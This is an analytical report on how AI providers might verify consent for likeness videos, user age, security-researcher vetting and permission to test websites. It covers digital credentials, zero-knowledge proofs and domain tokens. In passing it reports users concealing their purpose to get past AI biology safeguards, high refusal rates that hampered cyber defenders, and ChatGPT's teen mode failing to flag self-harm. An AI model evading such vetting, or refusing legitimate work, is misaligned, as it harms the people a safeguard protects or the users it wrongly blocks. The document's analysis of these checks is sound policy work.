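The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to biometric data that a company processes to identify a particular person. An ordinary photograph doesn't count until software processes it for that purpose, for instance by turning the face into a template. Processing such data is illegal unless an exception applies, and for a private AI provider the most obvious exception is the person's explicit consent. A face estimate that doesn't identify anyone generally falls outside this special protection, but the rest of the GDPR still applies, including the duty to collect no more data than the purpose requires.

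Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a private company to give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. The company must destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of its last contact with the person, whichever comes first. People can sue without proving any harm beyond the violation itself, for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. Since 2024, each person can recover only once for repeated scans of the same kind. Even so, a provider that negligently scanned 100,000 Illinois residents without releases could face claims of $100 million.

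Under both laws, the provider needs consent to scan a face before it can check whether the person consented to the video. Suppose the man uploads his colleague's photograph and gets another woman to pose as her in the live check. To compare the two faces, the provider has to make a template of each. If they match, the permission given by the woman on camera covers both templates. If they don't, which is the case the check is meant to catch, the provider has scanned the colleague's face without her permission.

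A US appeals court considered a similar problem in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024). Facebook had scanned faces in users' photographs to see whether they matched other users, and some of the photographs showed Clayton Zellmer, who had no account. The court held that the Illinois law can protect non-users, but ruled for Meta because the numbers Facebook had computed from his face couldn't identify him. A provider running a consent check might not be able to use that defence, since its comparison is meant to establish who is in the photograph.

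Providers can reduce the problem but not solve it. Software can detect that a photograph contains a face without identifying the person. The provider could then show the photograph to the person who claims to be in it, and compare the faces only after she confirmed that it was her. This would catch honest mistakes before any faces were compared, but it wouldn't stop an accomplice who lied. Legislators could also permit scans that protect the person scanned. The GDPR permits laws that allow biometric processing for reasons of substantial public interest, provided they are proportionate and include safeguards.

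### Can good design contain the risk?

Supporters of age checks argue that companies can limit the harm by collecting less data and deleting it sooner. The Australian trial concluded that the checks can be "private, robust and effective", and NIST has described face-based age estimates as a potential way to control access without compromising privacy. Biometric Update reports that Robin Tombs, a co-founder of Yoti, called the trial very bad news for opponents who say such checks are insecure and discriminatory. The age-check industry's trade association accepted that unnecessary data retention needed attention. In *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web*, McConvey (2026) presents the IDScan breach as a reason to replace stored scans with digital credentials, which let people prove a fact without handing over the document.

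Critics object to the collection itself. Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026) argues that age verification always turns into identity verification and that its dangers to privacy were foreseeable. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, called the trial's finding about tools for retracing users "an absolute nightmare" for privacy. The group's chair had resigned from the trial's advisory board over the preliminary report. Biometric Update responded that he had misunderstood the trial, which was meant only to test whether the technology was feasible.

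The economist George Ford argues that age checks may restrict adults' lawful speech more than they protect minors, because teenagers can use VPNs. Biometric Update's *Age verification for porn has unintended Constitutional costs* dismisses his assumptions as guesswork and cites the trade association's reply that few people would call speed limits useless, even though most drivers break them.

Critics have a stronger case against a company that stores millions of licences than against software that estimates age from a face on the user's phone and keeps nothing. A consent check can't work like the phone software, because it has to establish who someone is and keep a record of what she agreed to. The critics' objections are therefore stronger for consent checks than for age checks.

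A fake nude is itself a serious invasion of privacy, and many people would accept a face scan to prevent one, but few would think the scan worthwhile for a birthday greeting.

### A million uploads a day

Suppose a provider receives a million photographs of people a day, with an average of 1.5 faces in each. As in the earlier example, 2% of requests lack consent. A filter flags 2% of all requests as high-risk from their wording, and these include 60% of the requests that lack consent. Each check needs one template from the photograph and another from the live recording. Suppose also, for the table, that the check turns away 1% of rightful people and that everyone in a photograph gives the same answer about consent.

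| Per day | Verify everyone shown | Verify high-risk outputs only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uploads checked | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Faces checked | 1,500,000 | 30,000 |
| Templates processed, at most | 3,000,000 | 60,000 |
| Rightful people turned away | 14,700 | 120 |
| Violations the check could stop | 20,000 | 12,000 |

Universal verification would process up to 1.1 billion templates a year, compared with 22 million for the narrower check. The narrower check processes at most five templates for each violation it could stop. Each day, extending it to everyone would reach another 8,000 violations but would require processing up to 2.94 million more templates, or nearly 370 for each additional violation.

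Letting people enrol once and reuse the result would avoid most of the live recordings. But under universal verification, the provider would still have to process 1.5 million faces from photographs every day, and it would also hold a permanent collection of face templates that someone could steal.

If half of the 12,000 high-risk violators reworded their requests to avoid the filter, the narrower check could stop only 6,000 violations, but it would still process just seven templates for each one stopped. Banning realistic sexualised edits would cut the number of templates further. The provider could then require verification only for outputs such as realistic fake speeches and endorsements, and accept a specific self-declaration for birthday greetings.

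## Can a digital credential prove consent without revealing identity?

Even a provider that checks only high-risk requests may process tens of thousands of face templates a day. Digital credentials could reduce how much data it has to collect. A credential is a digitally signed record of a fact about a person, which the person keeps and shows on request. European governments are testing credentials that prove age, and a provider could adapt the same technology to consent.

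### How a credential proves age

The European Commission's *Threat Model* explains how its age-verification app works. An issuer checks a woman's age once, for example from the chip in her passport. It signs a record stating only that she is over 18 and sends it to the app on her phone. When she visits an adult site, the site sends the app a fresh random number. She approves the request with a PIN or a fingerprint, and the app replies with the record and an answer that depends on the random number. The site checks the issuer's signature against a public list of approved issuers without contacting the issuer, so the issuer doesn't learn which site she visited.

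Only the issuer has the secret key that produces its signature, but anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If someone alters the record, the signature no longer matches. Each site sends the credential holder a different number to answer, so a thief who captures one reply can't reuse it at the next site.

Other credentials contain several facts, such as the name and date of birth on a digital driving licence. Selective disclosure lets the holder show one field and hide the others. In a common version, the issuer combines each field with a random value, puts it through a one-way function, and signs the list of results. The woman reveals "over 18" and its random value. The site repeats the calculation and finds the result on the signed list, but it can't work out her name from the other entries.

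Two sites could still tell that she is the same person, because each would receive the same signature. One remedy is to issue many copies of the credential, each with a different signature, and use each copy once. The Commission recommends batches of 30, valid for up to three months.

A zero-knowledge proof goes further by cryptographically proving that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Her phone can use one to prove that it holds a validly signed "over 18" record without sending the record or the signature. In the classic method, the site sets random challenges that a phone without such a record can pass only by luck. If it has a one in two chance of passing each challenge, its chance of passing 20 in a row is about one in a million. Newer methods derive the challenges mathematically, so the phone sends a single message.

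The issuer also has to stop people from copying records. The phone creates its own secret key, ideally in a chip that never releases it, and the issuer includes the matching public key in the record. A copy is useless on a phone without the secret key. This binds the credential to a device, but anyone who knows the PIN can still use it. *Age Assurance v2.0* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes a stricter design in which the phone must scan the holder's live face or other biometrics each time it unlocks the credential.

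### What people can use in 2026

France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland are piloting the age-verification system in their national wallets, according to the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint*. These wallets are apps that will also hold identity cards, driving licences and other documents. Every EU country was supposed to offer one by 24 December 2026. Romania launched its wallet in September, according to Liang's *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (2026). But a Latvian official said in December practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

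AI providers may have to connect to these wallets anyway, to check users' ages. The EU's proposed KIDS Act would extend age checks to AI services and make wallets the long-term method, according to *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026).

The Commission's zero-knowledge proofs use Longfellow, a system Google released as open-source software in 2025. It works with the kind of signature issuers already put on digital identity documents, so they don't have to replace their equipment.

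Phones can also report a user's age without cryptographic proof. Apple and Google have built tools that let an app request the user's age range from the operating system or app store. California's A.B. 1043 will require operating systems to collect users' ages at registration and pass an age signal to apps. TechSpot's *California exempts Linux and open-source software from new age verification law* reports that state lawmakers have since passed a bill exempting Linux and other open-source software. If the person setting up the phone types in a birth date, the signal is a self-declared age that many apps can reuse.

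Such signals are less reliable than credentials because an app can't check whether the signal is true. Even so, in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) rank device-based checks above credentials for most purposes, reasoning that children can get around both and device-based checks have fewer side effects. They make an exception for content that criminal law bars minors from seeing, for which they consider credentials the minimum. A phone's signal would be little use for proving consent, because the request comes from the phone of the man who wants the video, not from that of the colleague whose consent is needed.

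### Reviews and flaws

Outside experts have examined the cryptography more thoroughly than the apps built around it. The Commission lists 2025 reviews of Longfellow by the security company Trail of Bits, the non-profit ISRG and a panel of academics, and says later releases fixed the problems they found. But in March 2026, Lueks and colleagues wrote that Google's approach relied on very recent advances and that the research community had not yet verified it.

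The Commission's demonstration app did worse. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Age Verification Fix Creates More Problems Than It Solves* reports that security consultant Paul Moore published a video in which he hacked it in two minutes. The American digital rights group EFF reports that a researcher got the system to accept the same "over 18" token repeatedly. The specification requires a new random number for every request, which should prevent such reuse if the software follows the requirement. The Commission now warns that its sample code is not ready for public use and that countries must add their own protections. It also warns that a phone's owner can manipulate the sample passport check, because it runs entirely on the phone and gives the issuer no independent evidence.

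Critics also doubt that the system protects privacy. EFF argues that issuers could track every use of a credential. The Commission's design doesn't require such tracking, since sites never contact the issuer. The Age Verification Providers Association replied that tracking depends on how people build and govern a system, not on zero-knowledge proofs themselves. *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns*, by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, warns more specifically that if an issuer keeps copies of the single-use records and a site hands over the ones it received, the two can match them and identify the visitor.

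Zero-knowledge proofs would prevent this matching, but EDRi pointed out that the specification only recommended them. The Commission made them mandatory in August 2026, with single-use records as a fallback for phones that can't produce the proofs. Sites have to accept the fallback, so some users will still depend on the issuer not to keep copies. According to EDRi, several governments don't intend to follow the Commission's specification at all.

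### Lending an anonymous credential

The features that protect honest users also hide people who lend their credentials. Suppose an adult enrols with his ID on 20 teenagers' phones. If his credential had a fixed serial number, a site would see the same number on 20 accounts and could block it. With zero-knowledge proofs, the site can't tell these accounts from those of 20 different adults. Only the issuer can notice that one man has enrolled 20 times.

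The Commission therefore relies on issuers to limit how often each person can enrol. Because credentials expire after three months, someone who lends one has to repeat the process, and a check that the phone and browser are near each other makes it harder to help someone remotely. These measures don't stop an adult from helping a teenager in the same room. The Commission considered checking the holder's biometrics at every use but rejected this as a "disproportionate invasion of privacy" for a yes-or-no question about age.

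Lending matters less for consent, because a borrowed credential would still have to match the face in the photograph.

### A consent credential in nine steps

A provider could combine these parts into a check for consent. One possible design would work as follows.

1. The colleague obtains a credential once. An issuer checks her face against her identity document, then signs a record containing her portrait and the public key of her phone.
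2. The man uploads her photograph and describes the video he wants. The provider's software detects a face without identifying it.
3. The provider writes a request that states the use, its limits and an expiry date. It adds a random number and gives the man a link to forward to her, so it doesn't need her contact details.
4. Her phone shows her the photograph and the terms. She can accept them, propose stricter ones or refuse.
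5. If she accepts, the phone confirms that she is the person holding it and signs the exact terms she saw.
6. The provider checks both signatures and the random number, and obtains evidence that the signed portrait matches the uploaded photograph.
7. It checks that her consent has not expired and that she has not withdrawn it.
8. It compares the man's prompt with the terms, generates the video and checks that the result stays within them.
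9. It logs the time, the man's account and a digital fingerprint of the signed terms, then deletes any face data it no longer needs.

The fingerprint comes from a one-way function, so someone who stole the log couldn't read the terms from it. The colleague and the man would each keep a full copy. In a dispute, either could produce it for the provider to check against the fingerprint. If both lost their copies, the log would show only that somebody had signed something.

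### The colleague's video

Suppose the man wants a one-minute video in which his colleague toasts a retiring manager. The request includes the script, allows one video and expires on Friday. She reads and signs it on Monday. The provider confirms that the script he submits matches the one she approved, then makes the video.

On Tuesday he changes the script so that she insults the manager. The provider refuses the request because the new text doesn't match the signed text, so it doesn't have to judge whether she would have minded the joke. Being able to check the exact words is the main advantage over a recorded consent statement, which may show that she agreed to a clone without showing what the clone may say.

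However, the provider would also refuse if he corrected a spelling mistake. She could avoid repeated requests by signing broader terms, such as "any friendly toast to our manager", but then software would have to decide what counts as friendly.

If she withdraws her consent on Wednesday, the provider refuses to make any more videos. The man could instead try to sign for her. A PIN would give little protection if they lived together and he knew it, so the phone should check her face when she signs. The Commission's objection to biometric checks is weaker here, because she would be approving a realistic imitation of her own face and would need the check only once for each set of terms. The phone would still need a reliable liveness check, and a face match wouldn't show whether he had pressured her.

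### What current wallets lack

A consent request has to tell the colleague what the provider wants to make. According to *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (2026), there is no plan to let websites display the purpose of a request in the EU wallet. She might see that a company wanted her portrait but not that it wanted to put her in a video. The wallet is meant to support electronic signatures on documents, so the provider could send her the terms as a document to sign.

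A fake request for consent would do more harm than a fake request for proof of age, because it could trick someone into signing away the use of her face. The Commission's age system lets any website ask for proof, since a dishonest site can learn at most that an anonymous visitor is over 18. A consent system, however, should accept requests only from registered providers. Plans for the EU wallet already include rejecting requests that go beyond what a service has registered to ask for.

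The colleague might also have to prove that she is an adult. Rufini and Visconti (2026), in *Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture*, found that people working together could present credentials from different wallets as if they belonged to one person. A provider that requested an age credential and a separate portrait could be fooled this way. It would be safer for the issuer to put the age and portrait in one credential. Rufini and Visconti also designed a fix for separate credentials, in which an issuer certifies that the credentials' keys are in the same phone.

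A credential may also remain valid after someone withdraws consent. The Commission's system doesn't require issuers to be able to cancel individual proofs of age, and relies mainly on their expiry after three months. The Commission considers this acceptable for a low-stakes fact like age, and advises adding cancellation where more is at stake. If consent lasted 90 days and people withdrew it at random times, a provider that relied only on expiry would keep honouring withdrawn consent for 45 days on average.

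Checking whether consent has been withdrawn can reveal information. *ShadowPath* (2026), which proposes more private checks, explains that services can link a person's visits if each check points to the same entry on a list. The colleague can avoid this by giving separate consent to each provider. To withdraw consent, she would contact that provider, which would only have to search its own records. A single consent that worked with every provider would be more convenient but would need a shared list.

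### Why the face can't stay hidden

For an age check, the phone only has to prove that its user holds a record from a trusted issuer showing they are over 18. That is true of millions of people, so the proof reveals almost nothing to the site about which of them is visiting.

To prove consent, the person in a photograph would have to show roughly that she holds a record from a trusted issuer, that the portrait in the record matches the photograph, and that she signed the terms for its use. Only she should be able to prove this. A zero-knowledge proof could hide her name, her date of birth and even the signed portrait in the record. It can't hide the photograph from the provider, because the statement she is proving refers to it and the provider needs it to make the video.

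The provider can therefore confirm her consent without learning her name, but anyone who recognises her in the picture can tell who agreed. Using a new key for each consent doesn't change this. If two providers kept the photographs, they could use face recognition to discover that the same woman had signed both sets of terms. They could match the photographs without any consent system, but the signed terms would add a reliable record of what she had agreed to.

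The same problem applies to voices. In addition, identity documents don't normally contain a voice sample, whereas a digital driving licence already includes a portrait. An issuer would have to record a sample, or the provider would have to go back to asking the speaker to read a statement aloud.

### Where the comparison happens

Some comparison of faces is unavoidable, but it doesn't have to take place on the provider's servers.

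| Where the comparison happens | What the provider receives besides the photograph | What the provider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's server | The signed portrait | Its own matching software |
| Colleague's phone | A signed answer: match or no match | That nobody has tampered with the phone |
| Colleague's phone, with a zero-knowledge proof | A proof that the approved software found a match | The proof system and the matching software |
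| Phone and server together, on encrypted data | The answer only | The encryption, and that the phone used the signed portrait |

Matching on the phone would make the biggest practical difference. In the earlier example of a million uploads a day, the narrower check processed up to 60,000 templates on the provider's servers. All of that processing could happen on phones instead. The provider would still receive the 20,000 photographs, but it wouldn't need to turn them into templates or collect reference portraits.

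An accomplice controls his own phone and could alter the software to report a false match, which is the same drawback the Commission identified in its sample passport check. Phone makers can supply evidence that an app is genuine, which makes tampering harder but not impossible. A zero-knowledge proof of the match would remove the need to trust the phone's software. But the phone would have to prove that it had run an entire face-recognition program correctly, which takes far more computation than proving a signature and an age.

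Comparing encrypted data protects the colleague's template from the provider, but the benefit is limited when the provider already has a clear photograph and could make its own template from it. The technique would be more useful for searching a large database, because the database's owner wouldn't learn whose picture the provider was checking, and the provider wouldn't see the other faces.

A provider could reasonably accept the phone's result for a birthday greeting but repeat the comparison on its own server for a realistic endorsement. The colleague would then share her portrait with the provider only when an impostor could do serious harm.

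### Registries and people who never enrol

A consent registry lets people state their wishes before anyone asks. RSL Media, the actor Cate Blanchett's non-profit, opened its free Human Consent Registry in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool* (2026). People can mark the use of their name, image or voice as allowed, allowed with terms, or prohibited. The law firm Venable's guide, *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026), explains that AI companies can check these choices before generating anything.

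A registry entry shows what somebody declared about a particular person. It is reliable only if the registry has checked that the declaration came from that person, and it has no effect on providers that never consult the registry. A blanket choice also doesn't suit every use. An actor may want to prohibit advertisements but allow satire, so "allowed with terms" could still lead to a separate request for each video.

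The registry is easiest to use when a prompt names someone famous. If the man uploads a photograph of his colleague without naming her, the provider has to search the registry by face, which would produce many false matches in a large registry.

The provider also has to decide how to treat people who have not registered. Suppose that 5% of the people depicted in the earlier 10,000 requests have registered, and that their entries are always correct. If the provider assumes that everyone else consents, it stops only ten of the 200 violations. If it assumes that everyone else refuses, it stops all 200 but also blocks 9,310 of the 9,800 permitted requests. When few people have registered, the default therefore affects the results far more than the accuracy of the entries does.

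Likeness-detection programmes work after publication. YouTube, for example, offers one to creators who verify themselves with an identity document and a video of their face. Software looks for enrolled creators' faces in other people's uploads and alerts them to matches, but people who haven't enrolled get no alerts. Creators can ask YouTube to remove the videos it finds. A match suggests that a video contains the creator's face, but YouTube learns whether the creator consented only when they review the video.

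Content-provenance standards attach signed information to a file, such as which camera or AI model produced it. Some versions can also carry permissions, including a request not to use the file for AI. The signer is usually the photographer or publisher, not the person in the picture, so a man who photographed his colleague could attach a permission she never gave. Most photographs have no such information, and a screenshot usually removes it, so a provider can't treat its absence as either consent or refusal.

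Personhood credentials prove that an account belongs to one real person without revealing which one. World, a company that scans people's irises, issues such a credential. A provider could not learn the colleague's wishes from it, but it could make bans more effective by stopping dishonest users from opening new accounts. In the earlier deterrence example, a ban cost a user $20 because he could replace his account. If a lasting ban felt like a loss of $200, the expected penalty at a 4% chance of punishment would rise from 80 cents to $8. That would deter about 16 of the 200 violators instead of one or two. The provider would have to require the credential from every user, including those who had never misused the service.

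A consent credential protects people who never enrol, because the provider doesn't make the video without a signature. But it also excludes people who would gladly appear but have no suitable phone or identity document, or who object to face recognition. A grandmother with an old phone, for example, couldn't approve a birthday video of herself. A provider could let these people record a one-off consent on video or sign in person with a trusted organisation, such as a notary.

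## Are conditions about the user easier to enforce?

When a condition concerns the user, the provider can check the user directly, just as a notary can record the grandmother's consent because she can come to the office. AI companies already check their users' ages and professional standing. Some security firms also check whether a customer is allowed to test a particular computer system, although that permission may have to come from someone else.

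### Predicting age from behaviour

OpenAI began predicting ChatGPT users' ages in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model considers the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics people discuss as a factor. The prediction can override the birth date a user entered at registration. YouTube infers ages in a similar way, according to Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's*.

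Since August, OpenAI has moved accounts it believes belong to minors into a version called ChatGPT for Teens. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that this version uses no romantic language and doesn't imply that the chatbot has feelings. Adults moved there by mistake keep their accounts and can prove their age to Persona, an outside firm, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate.

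OpenAI concedes that its age predictions are "not perfect" but gives no error rate. Appeals can correct only some of the mistakes, because a teenager who passes as an adult has no reason to complain. OpenAI emails adults it moves to the teen version, and they do have a reason to respond.

Suppose that 100,000 of a million accounts belong to teenagers, and that the software flags 80% of the teenagers and 3% of the adults. It wrongly flags 27,000 adults, but if nine in ten of them prove their age, only 2,700 remain in the teen version. The 20,000 teenagers it missed stay in the adult version. A more cautious setting might flag 90% of teenagers and 10% of adults. That would halve the number of missed teenagers and leave only 9,000 adults in the teen version after appeals, but 81,000 adults would have to show a selfie or an ID.

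Appeals therefore let a provider use a cautious age filter. They work less well for consent, because a man who is wrongly refused can't use his own face or passport to prove that his colleague agreed.

OpenAI stops predicting an account's age once Persona has verified it. This spares adults repeated checks, but if an adult completes the check on a teenager's account, OpenAI no longer uses the teenager's later behaviour as evidence of age. OpenAI could keep predicting age and ask for new proof when the evidence strongly contradicts the first check.

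Protections can also fail when the provider knows the user's age. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Testers posing as teenagers used accounts linked to a parent and talked about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour, but ChatGPT sent the parent no alert. Some other protections worked. The alerts failed because ChatGPT did not detect the danger, and a better age check would not have prevented that.

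### Vetting security professionals

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, they were to use it to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

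Security professionals write exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw, to show that the flaw is dangerous. Attackers need the same code to break in, so a provider often can't tell from the request whether a defender or an attacker is asking. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates as AI companies tried to keep these abilities from malicious hackers.

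Anthropic and OpenAI now relax their safeguards for users they have vetted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* covers its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier. OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration; description of the security work |
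| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also evidence of a security programme or of professional testing |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, for up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business verification; review of the intended work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate review for advanced security testing |

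For its Red Team tier, Anthropic accepts evidence such as a testing firm's accreditation or public credit for discovering a flaw. Smaller firms without such proof can combine a business registration, certified testers and a client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public register or on the issuer's website, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Consent can't be checked this way because no public body records who has agreed to appear in whose videos.

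An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also mentions the risk that, after Anthropic approves an applicant, someone could divert the capability or a government could compel access to it. Anthropic promises more caution with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

Approval can greatly change what users can do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of sensitive requests, such as bypassing a login. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol model completed 1.5% of them without Blue access and 2.0% with it. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. By late November, users also needed Red access to get fewer refusals from OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra model.

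### What vetting leaves open

Vetting establishes who someone is but doesn't show what they will do with the model. An accredited tester could use it against a former employer, or someone could steal the tester's account. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

To reduce the risk of stolen accounts, OpenAI requires individual members to have a hardware security key, a small device used for logging in. OpenAI checks signed information from the key that identifies the key's model, which is an attestation in the strict sense. By contrast, when an organisation "attests" to Anthropic that it runs background checks on staff, that is a self-declaration. Anthropic can check some other security controls itself. For example, a workspace on its developer platform stays inactive until the workspace's login keys meet the programme's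 rules.

Both companies keep some controls after approving a customer. Anthropic normally requires customers to let it retain their data so it can monitor for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Every tier still prohibits extortion and mass destruction of data. OpenAI keeps some safeguards for Red users. Each company can withdraw access, and by default neither lets approved customers use it to serve clients.

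The controls on clients matter because an intermediary can hide who is using a model. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that some users concealed their location and purpose. Anthropic also found requests coming through a platform that served many life-science researchers. Vetting such a platform would reveal little about the researchers who use it.

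Errors also happen during the identity check. OpenAI removed some individuals' Blue access after correcting a fault in its verification process, and asked them to apply again. It doesn't say how many accounts were affected or whether any belonged to people it should have refused. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports that OpenAI turned them down after they passed Persona's check, although Anthropic had approved them immediately. The researcher also says OpenAI's support staff had no way to escalate the case. This is one person's account, and the companies may have applied different criteria.

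### Access for biologists

OpenAI runs similar programmes for biology. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access to a specialised model, each with its own biological safeguards. OpenAI reviews an organisation's application to decide which tier it qualifies for, and American university labs can apply through a separate plan. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, reports that by June eligible organisations worldwide could apply. OpenAI also offers vetted organisations access to its general models, and asks applicants about their organisation and proposed uses (*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*).

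Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June with a broad biology filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release. Anthropic later narrowed the filter, but in August the model still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Vetted researchers can seek weaker restrictions through an invitation-only programme, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

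An institution's biosafety record is useful evidence about its laboratory, but it doesn't show why one of its researchers asked a particular question. Providers therefore still need to monitor users after admitting them, as they do in cybersecurity.

### Permission to test a website

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system to find its weaknesses. The authorisation has to come from whoever is responsible for the system, so a tester hired by a hospital needs the hospital's permission, just as the man needs his colleague's.

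Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has sold an AI agent for penetration testing since March. AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing* (2026) explains how a customer shows control over a public website. The customer enters its domain, such as example.com, and AWS generates a unique token. Someone then has to publish the token in the domain's public address records or at a set location on its web server. AWS allows the test only if it finds the right token there.

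If the customer is a testing firm, it can pass the token to the hospital's web administrator, who publishes it if the hospital agrees. AWS needs only the domain name to find the token, so it doesn't have to know the administrator's name or rely on the firm's claim that the hospital gave permission.

Other companies have the same rule. Pensar's *Verifying Domains* describes a token check for another AI testing service, meant to prevent unauthorised tests and provide evidence of permission. F5's *Verify Application in Web App Scanning* requires proof of ownership for its scanning tool. AWS and F5 also offer manual verification when a customer can't publish a token. AWS asks these customers to explain why they are allowed to run the test, so somebody has to judge the explanation.

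The token proves control of the domain, which isn't quite the same as permission, since an administrator could publish it without asking the hospital's management. The token is still much better evidence than a ticked box, because an outsider who wants to attack the hospital normally can't publish anything at its domain.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't require such proof for each target, and neither describes checking the particular target before a test begins. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that users own or have explicit permission to test. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams, which carry out simulated attacks, to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. Applicants for its Specialized tier must show they are authorised to test critical systems of the relevant type.

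Providers could add a consent check when an AI agent is about to attack a website, since the agent needs the site's address. This would be harder when a user asks only for code, because a tester may develop an exploit on a private copy of some software and never tell the model where the code will run.

OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partial substitute for OpenAI checking permission itself when security firms work on clients' systems. Approved firms can use OpenAI's models in engagements with defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight. The firm has to agree the scope with its client, so OpenAI relies on the firm it has vetted to obtain permission.

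### Why a face is harder

The provider can't tell from a photograph of the colleague where to send a request for consent. Face recognition might produce her name, but hundreds of other people could have the same name, and the provider would still need a way to contact her. In the credential design described earlier, the man forwards the request himself, so the provider also has to check that whoever answers matches the photograph.

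Social networks can sometimes do better. X, for example, could have asked the account that posted a photograph to approve any edit by Grok. The request would have gone to the colleague if she had posted the picture herself, but not if a friend had posted it.

### What makes a condition enforceable

The conditions differ in how easily a provider can obtain evidence and in how much it can afford to spend on a check.

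| Condition | Who can confirm it | Users to check | Value of access per user | Continuing account | Route to whoever must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User is an adult | Government that issued the ID | Very many | Varies | Usually | No one else needs to agree |
| User is a security professional | Registers and accreditation bodies | Few | High | Yes | Employer, through its verified account |
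| User may test a website | Whoever controls the domain | Few | High | Usually | The domain |
| Person shown agrees to a video | That person | Potentially very many | Often low | Not always | Usually only through the user |

To enforce a condition, a provider most needs an authoritative issuer that can confirm the relevant fact, or a way to reach the person who must agree. Having few users doesn't help if nobody can confirm the fact. Age checks show that a provider can enforce a condition across many users if an issuer exists and most people never need to show a document.

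A provider can more easily afford to review users carefully when each one spends a lot. If a review costs $100, it equals 0.5% of a security firm's $20,000 annual bill, but 100 times the price of a $1 birthday video.

A ban also costs users more when they place a high value on keeping their access. At the 4% chance of a ban assumed earlier, the expected penalty was 80 cents for a user with a $20 account, but it would be $2,000 for a security firm that valued its access at $50,000. The threat of a ban won't deter an attacker who needs the model only once.

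Some commercial uses of people's likenesses have most of these features. A film studio may be worth a careful review, expect to remain a customer and know how to reach an actor's agent. The provider could verify the studio once, then ask the agent to confirm each actor's consent. The provider would have to get the agent's contact details from a union or another independent source, because a dishonest studio could supply an accomplice's address.

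## What should an acceptable-use policy require?

Having an agent confirm consent works for a film studio, but no provider could review every user who wants to animate a holiday photograph. An acceptable-use policy therefore needs different rules for different outputs, and a way to decide which rule applies to each.

### Five questions for each condition

Anyone drafting or judging a use condition can ask:

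1. Whose fact is it? It may concern the user, the person shown or something the user will do later.
2. Who could vouch for it, and can the provider reach them?
3. How much harm does a false claim do?
4. What does the check cost honest users in time, data and wrongful refusals?
5. How easily can a refused user get the same output elsewhere?

The answers about whose fact it is and who could vouch for it show which checks are possible. The other answers show whether a check is worth running. Let *k* be the harm of one forbidden output, measured in wrongful refusals, and let *t* be the burden of completing the check, in the same unit. With the earlier symbols, and if a forbidden output does the same harm wherever the user makes it, a check does more good than harm when

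*p* × *s* × (1 − *d*) × *k* > (1 − *p*) × (*b* + *t*).

Suppose that 2% of requests lack consent, and that a check stops 95% of these but half of the users it stops get the content elsewhere. Suppose also that the check wrongly refuses 3% of honest users, and that the minute on camera it requires is a fiftieth as bad as a wrongful refusal. The check is then worthwhile if a violation does more than about five times the harm of a wrongful refusal. If 20% of honest users fail the check or give up, the threshold rises to about 23 times. A fake endorsement would probably be harmful enough to justify the check in both cases, but an unwanted birthday greeting might not be in either.

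| | Sexualised image | Realistic video of a private person | Cloned voice | Restored family photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose fact? | Person shown | Person shown | Speaker | People shown, or their relatives |
| Who could vouch? | That person | That person, through a link | Speaker, by reading a new sentence | Often nobody the provider can reach |
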